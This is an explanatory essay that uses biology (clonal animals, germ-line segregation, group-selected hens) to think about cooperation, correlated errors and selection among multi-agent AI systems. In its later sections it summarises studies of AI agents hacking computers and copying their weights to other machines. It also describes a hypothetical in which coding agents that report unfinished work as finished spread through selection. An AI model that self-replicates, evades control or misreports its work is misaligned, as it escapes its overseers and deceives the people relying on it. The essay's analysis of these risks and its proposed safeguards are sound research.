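Some animals start as clones and later become chimeras, organisms with cells from more than one genetic lineage. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* can fuse, and some strains then stop building the shared body. Their cells are found only among the stem cells in the blood and in the gonads, so they reproduce at the other strain's expense.

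### Animals that manage without a bottleneck

The theory just described predicts that animals such as *Hydra*, many anemones and some flatworms should be full of cheating cells. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, buds off a new, many-celled individual every few days. Many anemones split and regrow the missing parts. Asexual strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduce only by splitting, yet laboratories have kept them for decades and they seem to function as well as the sexual strains. *Hydra* and the flatworms also lack a separate germ line. Throughout life they keep stem cells that can become either body cells or eggs and sperm, so a selfish mutation always has a route into the next generation.

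Howe and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one. Occasional sex may be enough, since even a rare bottleneck restores clonality, and a selfish lineage may need many cell divisions to establish itself. Some apparently asexual species may have sex that nobody has observed. Competition among bodies eliminates those with the most selfish cells, and a body can also restrain its cells by confining stem cells to particular sites. Animals that never pass through a bottleneck may not last, which would explain why they seem rare.

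Another explanation comes from ants. Colonies with several queens, or with queens that mate many times, arose only after workers had become sterile. A worker who can't found a colony has less to gain by cheating, so the colony can tolerate lower relatedness. Animals may likewise have taken on the risk once their cells could no longer live alone. However, splitting and flexible stem cells are so widespread that the first animals may already have had both, which counts against this explanation.

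Biologists cannot yet tell which explanation is right. Asexual flatworms carry more varied mitochondrial DNA than sexual ones, so selection among their cells has more variation to act on, but there is little data on whether such selection occurs. Either way, these animals weaken the argument for a bottleneck in every generation more than they weaken the argument for clonality. When a flatworm splits, the cells in both halves descend from common ancestors by division and differ only by new mutations, so the worm is much closer to a clone than a mixed slug is.

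### Copies of a model compared with clonal cells

By the same standard, instances of one model are more alike than the cells of any animal, because their weights do not mutate while they run.

But shared weights do not align AI instances the way shared genes align cells. Because neighbouring cells carry the same genes, natural selection has produced cells that act as though their neighbours' success were their own. Identical weights give every instance the same dispositions, but instances with the same dispositions can still work against each other if their instructions differ. Two identical heat pumps in one room will do the same if one is set to 18 degrees and the other to 24. If the model in the online shop has learned to do whatever completes its own brief, each of its five copies will pursue a different brief, and a working checkout page will not count as success for the test subagent.

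Shared weights make agents easier to predict. Perrault and Wilder (2026) note in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that very similar agents may need little explicit communication, because each can guess what the other will do, such as where it will look for messages. This would reduce miscoordination even among agents that don't care about each other.

Similarity can also give a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate. Suppose two copies must each decide, without communicating, whether to pay into a common fund, and each expects the other to reason exactly as it does. Then either both will pay or neither will, and both are better off if both pay. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reasoning also requires the copies to have much the same information, and subagents with different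 briefs don't.

Two copies of a model can soon reach opposite conclusions because their contexts differ. Starting a fresh instance from a short brief acts somewhat like a bottleneck, because the previous instance's accumulated confusion is discarded with its context. A memory file that many instances read and add to is more like a flatworm splitting, because it passes on sound and mistaken entries together. But animals benefit from a bottleneck because other bodies outcompete a body full of mutant cells. A flaw in the weights or the brief is present in every copy that starts from them, and someone has to find it by testing.

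A group of models from several vendors is analogous to a chimera. In an animal, mixing cell lineages lowers relatedness and makes it easier for some cells to cheat. Models have no relatedness to lower, so this reason for avoiding mixtures does not apply to them. Different models might still cooperate less well if they treat copies of themselves as allies and other models as outsiders, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

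### Whether models cooperate more with their copies

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. With two players, each point in the pool returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 while the pair gains 0.6. Each player ends the round with 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes. A player that valued its partner's points as much as its own would always contribute all 10.

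In the first experiment, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and in some games the instructions falsely told each model that its opponent was a copy of itself. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed on average 2.3 points less per round when playing a supposed copy than when playing "another AI agent", but when both were told to maximize their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, both differences shrank to half a point or less.

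In their last experiment, four real copies of a model played each game. Sonnet 4, when instructed to favour the group, contributed up to about 2.5 points more if told that the others were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The players were copies whether or not the instructions mentioned it, so this experiment measures the effect of telling them. None of the three experiments measures whether identical weights by themselves make models cooperate.

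Perrault and Wilder tested newer models in an invented economy where each instance earns credits for tasks, pays 10 credits a round to keep running, and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. The model chooses between packages that favour itself or another instance, which the researchers describe in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other's credits as highly as its own when the other was described as its "continuation", its "fork", or a model with different weights but similar goals. It valued them less when the other had the same weights but a different history, so for this model similar goals counted for more than shared weights.

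The wording also mattered a great deal. Perrault and Wilder described both the continuation and the fork as an instance with the same weights and context, and changed only the name. Sol often accepted its own shutdown when that brought its "continuation" 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for its "fork". Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, was generous to nearly every kind of counterpart, and began to favour its copies only when the instructions described the game as a training evaluation that would run many times. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models do not have stable dispositions in this area, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

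Experiments on favouritism need to account for what an agent gives up by favouring its group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups that allocate points to one another over ten rounds. In the original version, as in every comparable published study its authors could find, the deciding agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider and kept none. Much of the apparent group loyalty depended on the deciding agent having nothing to lose. Shared history had a more durable effect, which grew for up to 20 rounds before levelling off and extended to strangers with the same group label.

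A group of models from different vendors could develop factions in that way if the agents can see which vendor made each model. Researchers can test this by keeping the models the same and changing only the labels, as *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does. If hiding the labels removes the factions, an engineer can mix vendors' models without creating factions.

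### The cost of sameness

Genetic uniformity has drawbacks in nature too. Howe and colleagues mention that insect colonies with more genetic diversity can be more resistant to parasites. For AI agents, the main drawback is that copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* agents each estimate some quantity, and their errors average out to zero over many questions. Each error has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by *n*²:

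[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

More agents shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. With ten agents and ρ = 0.6, the result is 0.6σ² + 0.04σ² = 0.64σ², compared with 0.1σ² if the errors were independent. A thousand agents would only bring it down to about 0.6σ². The same formula gives the number of independent agents that would do as well as the group, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ):

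| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 30 agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For language models, measured correlations range from about 0.4 to 0.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough estimate. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from two different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

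These correlations come from mistakes the copies share, not from the copies influencing one another. On any single question, a model's answers scattered independently around its typical answer, which was often wrong by a factor of ten or more. Averaging the answers removes the scatter but not the shared mistake. After three rounds of debate, the copies agreed far more closely, but the shared mistake stayed the same size.

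Larger commercial models also err together. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that even 32 judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The studies measure error in different ways, so their correlations are not directly comparable.

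As models become more accurate, their errors may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models were more likely to share errors, even when they came from different companies. Similar training text is one plausible cause. Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys would also make models agree on wrong answers, although Fortuna and Bertalanič found that removing suspect questions from their own test changed little.

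Voting does help with some kinds of error. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer to a mathematics problem can win the most votes even when a model gets it less than half the time, provided the wrong answers scatter over many values. Repeated sampling therefore corrects slips but not misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of misconceptions, in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

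Mixing models from different vendors is thus safer than the comparison with chimeras suggests, since it gives up no kinship, but it also adds less diversity than the number of vendors implies. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error fell by 6.6% relative to teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The choice of members also matters. Li and colleagues started with a panel of the most accurate judges and replaced up to two strong models that duplicated others with weaker ones that made different errors. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of its diversity rose by 25 to 56%.

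In the online shop, the security subagent has the same weights as the subagent that wrote the checkout code, so it may well miss a flaw for the same reason the other introduced it. A reviewer running another vendor's model would be somewhat more likely to catch the flaw. The owner would gain more from a check that does not depend on any model's judgement, such as a script that logs in as one customer and tries to open another customer's addresses.

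## Selection, design and cooperation without competing collectives

A single-cell bottleneck, in which each body grows from one cell, puts cheating cells and cooperating cells in separate bodies. This protects cooperation only if the bodies of cheating cells then lose out to bodies of cooperating cells. Groups of AI agents seldom compete in that way. Whether such competition is necessary depends on what it does for cooperation and whether engineers can get the same result by design.

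### How cooperators can lose in every group and still gain overall

Selection within a group favours the members that leave more offspring than their neighbours. Selection between groups favours the groups that produce more of the next generation. A cooperator that pays a cost to help its group does badly by the first measure and well by the second. George Price, who was working in London on Hamilton's theory, derived an equation that adds up the two effects. Its two-level form is

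Δ*P* = Cov(*W*, *p*)/*w* + E(*W* Δ*p*)/*w*

Each group has a share of cooperators *p* and an average number of offspring per member *W*. For the whole population, *P* is the share of cooperators and *w* is the average number of offspring per member. Δ is the change over one generation. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member, so the first term measures selection between groups. E is the average over the groups, which are of equal size here. The second term measures selection within groups.

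In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 members each, with 80% cooperators in one and 20% in the other. A defector leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the fraction of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator leaves 0.5 fewer. All offspring behave like their parents.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
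| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.1 | 0.9 | |
| Cooperators after | 1,680 of 2,200 (76.4%) | 180 of 1,300 (13.8%) | 1,860 of 3,500 (53.1%) |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises in the population, because group A, where most of them live, produces most of the offspring. The groups average 2.2 and 1.3 offspring per member, and the population averages 1.75. Each group differs from the population average by 0.45 in offspring per member and by 0.3 in its share of cooperators. The covariance is 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, and dividing by 1.75 gives a between-group term of +0.077. Within the groups, *W*Δ*p* is 2.2 × (0.764 − 0.8) = −0.08 in A and 1.3 × (0.138 − 0.2) = −0.08 in B. Dividing their average by 1.75 gives a within-group term of −0.046. The two terms add up to +0.031, the rise from 50% to 53.1%.

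Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The variance between the groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so relatedness within a group is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, if we count a cooperator among those it helps. Each cooperator gives up 0.5 offspring and adds two to its group. Cooperation spreads because 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5. If the groups were at 75% and 25%, relatedness would be 0.25 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the share of cooperators would stay the same.

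If the two groups simply carry on, the cooperators' share peaks at about 58% after three generations and then falls, because by then group A makes up most of the population and defectors are spreading inside it. The gain lasts only if something keeps creating new differences between groups, as the bottleneck does in most animals.

### Hens bred by the cage

In a crowded cage, a hen that pecks her neighbours may lay well while the others suffer or die. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) credits the geneticist Bruce Griffing with working out that if the genes that help a hen lay also harm her cagemates, breeding from the best individual layers makes the flock's hens more harmful to one another. Griffing recommended choosing among whole families instead of among individual hens.

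In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) put this into practice with a line of White Leghorns, starting in 1982. He housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%. This was about the same as the 9.1% in an unselected control line, whose hens lived in single cages with no cagemates to peck them. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, though the hens also laid more often. Most of the improvement in survival had appeared by the third generation.

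The control hens in this comparison lived alone, so better management of the shared cages could have caused some of the improvement. Muir and colleagues describe a later comparison that largely rules this out. Researchers put hens from three lines into twelve-bird cages without trimming their beaks. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected line and 89% of a commercial line that breeders had spent another 20 years selecting for productivity in single cages. When housed alone, the commercial hens laid more eggs than either of the other lines.

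The method does not require families. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments in which Michael Wade put flour beetles into groups at random, then selected whole groups for breeding to produce larger or smaller populations. Both kinds of group selection worked, but selection of individuals did not.

In Muir's experiment, the breeder compared whole cages of hens and bred from the best, since cages do not compete on their own. An engineer could similarly test complete teams of agents and keep the instructions of the best team. Developers who choose models by how well each performs alone may run into the same problem as the breeders of the commercial hens. They also may not, since agents do not fight over food and space, and a model that does well alone may also be a good teammate. Developers could check by ranking models on solo tests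 and again by the results of teams that include them. If the two rankings agree, they do not need to select by team.

### A shared reward in place of competing groups

Engineers can choose a goal for a group of agents and train every member towards it, whereas Muir could not give his hens a goal and had to breed them for generations. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes team settings, where all agents receive the same reward, from mixed-motive settings, where each agent has its own. In a team setting, no agent can raise its reward by lowering a teammate's. The ancestors of our cells reproduced on their own, so early bodies had to suppress conflict that already existed between cells. Agents trained on a team reward need not start with such conflict, and this is the best reason to doubt that they need competing collectives.

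A shared reward makes it hard to work out how much each agent contributed, which engineers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose developers train the online shop's five subagents as a team, and each receives 10 points if orders go through on the finished site. The test subagent writes weak tests, but the other four do good work and orders go through. The test subagent still gets its 10 points, so training reinforces its weak testing along with the others' good work. Over many runs, strong tests will earn slightly more because they catch more faults, but variation in the other four agents' work can hide the difference. Du and colleagues describe how agents can become complacent under a shared reward, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem. Training has failed to correct such an agent, but the agent is not defecting, because it has no separate interest to serve.

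One remedy, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares what an agent did with what it might have done while its teammates' actions stay fixed. Suppose the team can expect 6 points if the test subagent writes weak tests and 9 if it writes strong ones, and the subagent currently does each half the time. Its baseline is the average, 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. Weak tests then score 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 and strong tests score +1.5, so training discourages weak tests even in runs where the team did well. The 6 and the 9 are estimates from another trained network, and errors in them can make the credit wrong.

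Value decomposition networks learn a separate score for each agent's action, and these scores add up to the team's expected reward. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest score. This works badly when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. Suppose the migration and checkout subagents each pick one of two field names at the same moment, and the team earns 1 point if the names match and 0 if they don't. The scores would have to total 2 across the two matching combinations and 0 across the two mismatched ones. But both totals are sums of the same four scores, so no set of scores can fit. A later method, QMIX, requires only that the team's value never fall when an agent's score rises. It cannot represent this task either, because which name is better for one agent depends on what the other picks.

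Teams of language models have the same problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in training these teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that give every agent the team's reward without dividing it up, and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding. Other methods use Shapley values, which measure how much the result improves when an agent joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Calculating them exactly requires testing every subset of the team, and the number of subsets grows from 32 for five agents to more than a billion for thirty. Developers can test a sample of the subsets instead, but the survey describes even this as intractable for teams of industrial size.

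*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes M-GRPO, a method that estimates each agent's contribution by comparing the results of differently composed teams, and judges the agent's individual steps separately. This brings back comparison between groups, but only to find out which agent needs correcting.

Rewarding each agent for its own results would make credit easier to assign, but it can create the conflict that a team reward avoids. Du and colleagues give the example of footballers who receive a bonus for every goal they score and may then shoot when they should pass. But a team reward shapes behaviour only in the situations that training covers, so if an orchestrator later gives the test subagent a narrow brief, the subagent may still treat that brief as its whole job.

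### Cooperation that cheats have tested

The main argument for evolved cooperation is that its safeguards have been tested against cheats that no designer had to imagine. Large bodies constantly produce mutant cells, and for hundreds of millions of years, the bodies that failed to restrain them left fewer descendants. An agent trained only with partners that share its reward has never encountered one that exploits it. Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar partners as a major challenge, because an agent has to cooperate with those that reciprocate and still resist exploitation. To learn this, it needs to train with partners that behave in sufficiently varied ways.

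Selection does little to prevent cancers that appear in old age, because they barely affect how many offspring an animal leaves. It also prepares a population only for conditions like those in which it took place, as the commercial hens show. A long history of cooperation is therefore less useful if the agents will work in conditions their predecessors never faced.

Evolved and designed parts also differ less sharply than it first appears, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes ordinary training as a kind of variation and selection inside the network. The weights start out varied, and training amplifies the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. But this process doesn't expose a model to cheats. A tumour spreads by outgrowing its neighbours even as it damages the body, whereas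 training tends to weaken any pattern that increases the network's error.

Engineers could provide some of the missing experience by placing deliberately selfish agents in some of the training teams and keeping the instructions and safeguards of the teams that still did the job. This would be group selection in Muir's sense, based on failed test runs rather than hen deaths. It would prepare teams only for the kinds of cheating that the engineers, or the agents they use to search for weaknesses, can produce.

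### When people keep some agents and drop others

Competition among agents can also arise unplanned. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. A subagent leaves no offspring, but its configuration (instructions, stored memory, tools and weights) can outlast it, and people copy configurations that work.

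Suppose a company offers 100 versions of a coding agent, each with different instructions. Every month it keeps the 20 that users rate highest and makes five slightly altered copies of each. This meets all three conditions for selection. Suppose also that one version in ten reports unfinished work as finished, and that these versions survive one and a half times as often as honest ones because users rarely check. The ratio of overstating to honest versions starts at 1 to 9 and grows by half each month. After six months it is about 11.4 to 9, so 56% of the versions overstate what they have finished. The trait can spread this way without anyone asking for it or any version wanting to survive.

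*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection is already routine in AI, but that modern systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic entities. This is truer of weights than of whole agents, whose instructions anyone can copy and edit. Some developers also create variation on purpose. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes methods that maintain many versions of an agent and improve them through mutation, recombination and selection. Agents can also pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, to distinguish it from Darwinian selection among existing variants.

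### The dispute over evolvable AI

Whether selection of this kind is dangerous depends partly on who controls it. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will give AI systems drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development looks more like domestication, in which people choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. They agreed that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

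Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without such control. They worry that development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

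Müller and colleagues object that domestication is a poor guide to AI, because farmers selected for traits such as milk or fur that did not affect their control over the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that decades of selecting stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. But chess programs can act only on a chessboard, so they are weak evidence about agents that can use a browser or run code.

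The hens are better evidence, and they support both sides of the argument. People controlled the commercial line's reproduction throughout, yet selecting for egg production produced birds that killed one another in shared cages. So breeders can produce a harmful trait without wanting it if they measure success where the harm does not show. But the hens never escaped their breeders' control, and the remedy was a different breeding programme.

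The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and that different users may select for engagement, evasion of filters or the ability to attack. Boudry compares this to how many independent breeders produced dog breeds. He accepts that some users will breed harmful agents, but attributes the harm to those users' intentions rather than to blind evolution. This distinction helps identify who is responsible, but does little to protect anyone whose systems the agents attack.

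Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about testing. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but will fail about 100 times in a million uses. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testing is limited in this way but notes that dog breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is limited, however, because dog breeders never had to release a million identical copies of one animal.

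Boudry also argues that language models do not really deceive in the biological sense, because deceiving someone does not affect a deployed model's future propagation. That is plausible for a model whose developers ignore the results of its conversations. It does not hold for the 100 coding agents, because their instructions spread when their reports convince users. The deception would belong to a lineage of instructions, and no single agent would need a lasting goal.

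Müller and colleagues support their claim that the danger is near by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited security weaknesses to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Copying alone does not meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, because the copies must also differ, pass on their differences and succeed at different rates. Even so, both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They also agree that imperfect attempts to eradicate such agents would favour those best at evading control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller and colleagues think the worst outcomes are serious enough to justify regulation now.

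Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five checks for whether a system is getting close to this point: whether it can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, what makes them vary, what selects among them, and what the agents can reach outside the system. The online shop's orchestrator starts new instances, but it discards their briefs when the job ends, so nothing accumulates. If it kept the briefs that had worked, rewrote them and reused the best, it would have all five properties except broad access to the outside world. Rana and Singh recommend that developers of high-impact systems keep records of each agent's lineage, make every variant revocable and forbid agents to deploy themselves without supervision.

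## Germ and soma: who may copy itself and who may change the weights

Natural selection depends on inherited differences. In many animals, only the cells that make eggs and sperm pass on their genes, so offspring inherit almost none of the mutations in their parents' body cells. Engineers could put a similar barrier between the agents that do a job and later models, though agents have more ways around it than body cells do.

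### When the germ line separates

The germ line is the lineage of cells that carries the genome from one generation to the next, and the soma is the rest of the body. Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, defines segregation as the physical separation of the germ line from the somatic lineages, after which offspring cannot inherit a mutation that arises in a somatic cell. Differentiation is a separate process in which a cell becomes a recognizable germ cell. It normally causes segregation, because specialized cells rarely revert, but a lineage can separate from the others long before its cells look any different.

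Many animals separate germ cells from body cells early. The roundworm *C. elegans* sets its germ line aside after four cell divisions, a mouse after about six and a half days, and a human embryo after several weeks. If researchers remove the first germ cells from a *C. elegans* embryo, it grows into an otherwise normal worm with no eggs or sperm. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* points out that earlier separation gives a selfish mutation less time to get into the germ line. In *Hydra* and other animals without a separate germ line, such a mutation can get into reproductive cells at any point in the animal's life.

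Plants may separate germ from soma earlier than biologists usually assume. A shoot grows leaves and stems before flowers, so if the separation happens late, a mutation in a branch could end up in its seeds. Lanfear argues that biologists accepted late separation on thin evidence. Plant germ cells do differentiate late, but that only sets the latest time at which they could have separated. In one experiment on thale cress, researchers used a dye that becomes visible only after a cell has divided. A few cells in the growing tip first showed the dye around the time of flowering, so they may not have divided until then.

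Lanfear considers it beyond doubt that some plants have at least a "functional germline", a lineage that produces both body and reproductive tissue but divides so rarely that it picks up few mutations. If it divides few enough times per generation, it may hardly matter when the germline separates from body tissue.

### Buss's argument and why cancer survives it

In the 1980s the biologist Leo Buss argued that early segregation of the germ line is a product of conflict among cells. If a body cell can still give rise to eggs or sperm, a mutation that makes it multiply at its neighbours' expense improves its chance of founding the next generation, and the offspring inherit the mutation. Once body cells can no longer enter the germ line, any advantage from multiplying faster ends when the animal dies. They can increase the copies of their genes in the next generation only by helping the germ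 cells, which are their relatives. Buss also proposed that the separation could spread because a mutation causing earlier segregation, if it arose while body cells could still enter the germ line, would be present in every cell of the offspring.

Biologists have since emphasized the single-cell bottleneck more. Howe and colleagues point out that the first animals probably had few cells, so selfish mutations would seldom have arisen before the animal reproduced. They think the division into germ and soma probably began because it made the group of cells more productive, and that conflict may later have caused germ and soma to separate earlier in development. In the alga *Volvox* and its relatives, for example, a cell cannot keep swimming for long while it reproduces, so *Volvox* has some cells that swim and others that reproduce.

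*Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* offers a rival explanation based on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have their own DNA. When copying that DNA produces many errors, an early germ line helps by limiting copying. When copying is accurate, many rounds of cell division can help, because they sort good and bad mitochondria into different eggs and selection can remove the bad ones. This would explain why so many organisms do well without a separate germ line. Lanfear objects that a model of this kind leaves out chloroplast DNA, which in plants mutates faster than mitochondrial DNA. If the mitochondrial account is right, early segregation in animals is poor evidence that they needed it to control selfish cells, though it would still have the effect that Buss described.

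Segregating the germ line keeps mutations in an animal's other cells from passing to its offspring. It does not prevent cancer, because selection also acts among the cells of a body during its lifetime. Suppose one cell in a million carries a mutation that lets its lineage grow 10% faster per round of division. Its descendants will make up half the tissue after about 145 rounds, which takes less than three years if the tissue renews itself weekly.

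### Two rules for agents

For AI agents, the separation becomes two rules. Under the copying rule, a subagent may not start a copy of itself that outlasts its job. Under the weights rule, nothing a subagent does in a task may change the weights of later models. The orchestrator in the online shop could still start as many subagents as the job needed, but the migration subagent could not schedule a copy of itself to keep watching the database after the owner thought the work was over.

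The argument for the copying rule goes as follows:

1. The owner gives a subagent its permissions for one job.
2. A copy that outlasts the job may keep those permissions when nobody is checking its work.
3. If that copy can start further copies, their number can grow without anyone deciding that it should, and stopping them means finding every one.
4. A subagent seldom needs a lasting copy, because it can ask the orchestrator for help or report that the work is unfinished.
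5. The rule therefore costs little and prevents a harm that is hard to undo.

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because some jobs, such as watching for fraudulent orders, have no natural end. For those jobs, the owner could authorize a permanent agent with a named person responsible for it.

The argument does not require the copies to evolve. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) notes that a model that copies its weight file exactly can multiply but cannot evolve, because the copies do not vary. Hintze also built tiny models that mutated their own weights as they copied themselves. At the highest mutation rate tested, most populations died out, and in all twelve that survived, the same small mutation had disabled the instruction that made further mutations. Tiny models with a simple task are weak evidence about large ones, but these results suggest that the danger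 from copied weights lies in how many copies there are and how hard they are to remove. Selection can still act on the agents' notes and instructions, as in the example of the 100 coding agents.

The weights rule rests on different premises:

1. Every instance of a later model runs on the same weights, so a change to them reaches all its users.
2. A subagent works to a narrow brief, and behaviour that completes the brief may not serve the owner.
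3. If developers train on whatever completed the brief, they make that behaviour more common in later models.
4. Nobody can reliably find a bad habit in the weights and delete it.
5. Developers should therefore keep what subagents do in their tasks out of training.

Here the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Training on real work also spreads good habits, and developers can discard the bad examples they recognize. The rule makes sense to the extent that they miss others.

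Buss's argument applies only partly to subagents. Segregation takes away a selfish cell's evolutionary reward, but a subagent gets no such reward for influencing later models, unless training has led it to pursue that influence. The weights rule mainly stops bad habits from building up from one model to the next. Like segregation, it does nothing about damage within one lifetime. A subagent that deletes the customers' addresses has harmed the shop, even if no later model learns from it.

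### Whether agents can already copy themselves

The copying rule matters more if agents can break it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working replica of itself, with its weights, code and supporting software, on other machines without human supervision.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests agents on simplified versions of the tasks involved in self-replication. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 such evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions,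 where an agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without being detected. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would have only a 13% chance of passing all four. UK AISI does not claim that a model able to do every component task could replicate from start to finish.

Later tests cover the whole sequence. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes experiments in which the security lab Palisade Research had agents break into other computers and set up working replicas there. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% rate, installing the weights of another company's model rather than its own, which customers and their agents cannot access. Agents built on the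 openly available Qwen models did copy their own weights, and their replicas produced further replicas. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic studied much smaller models, which could run on cheap household devices. These models completed many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match them by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Replicas of these small models might take days to double in number, but they would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off.

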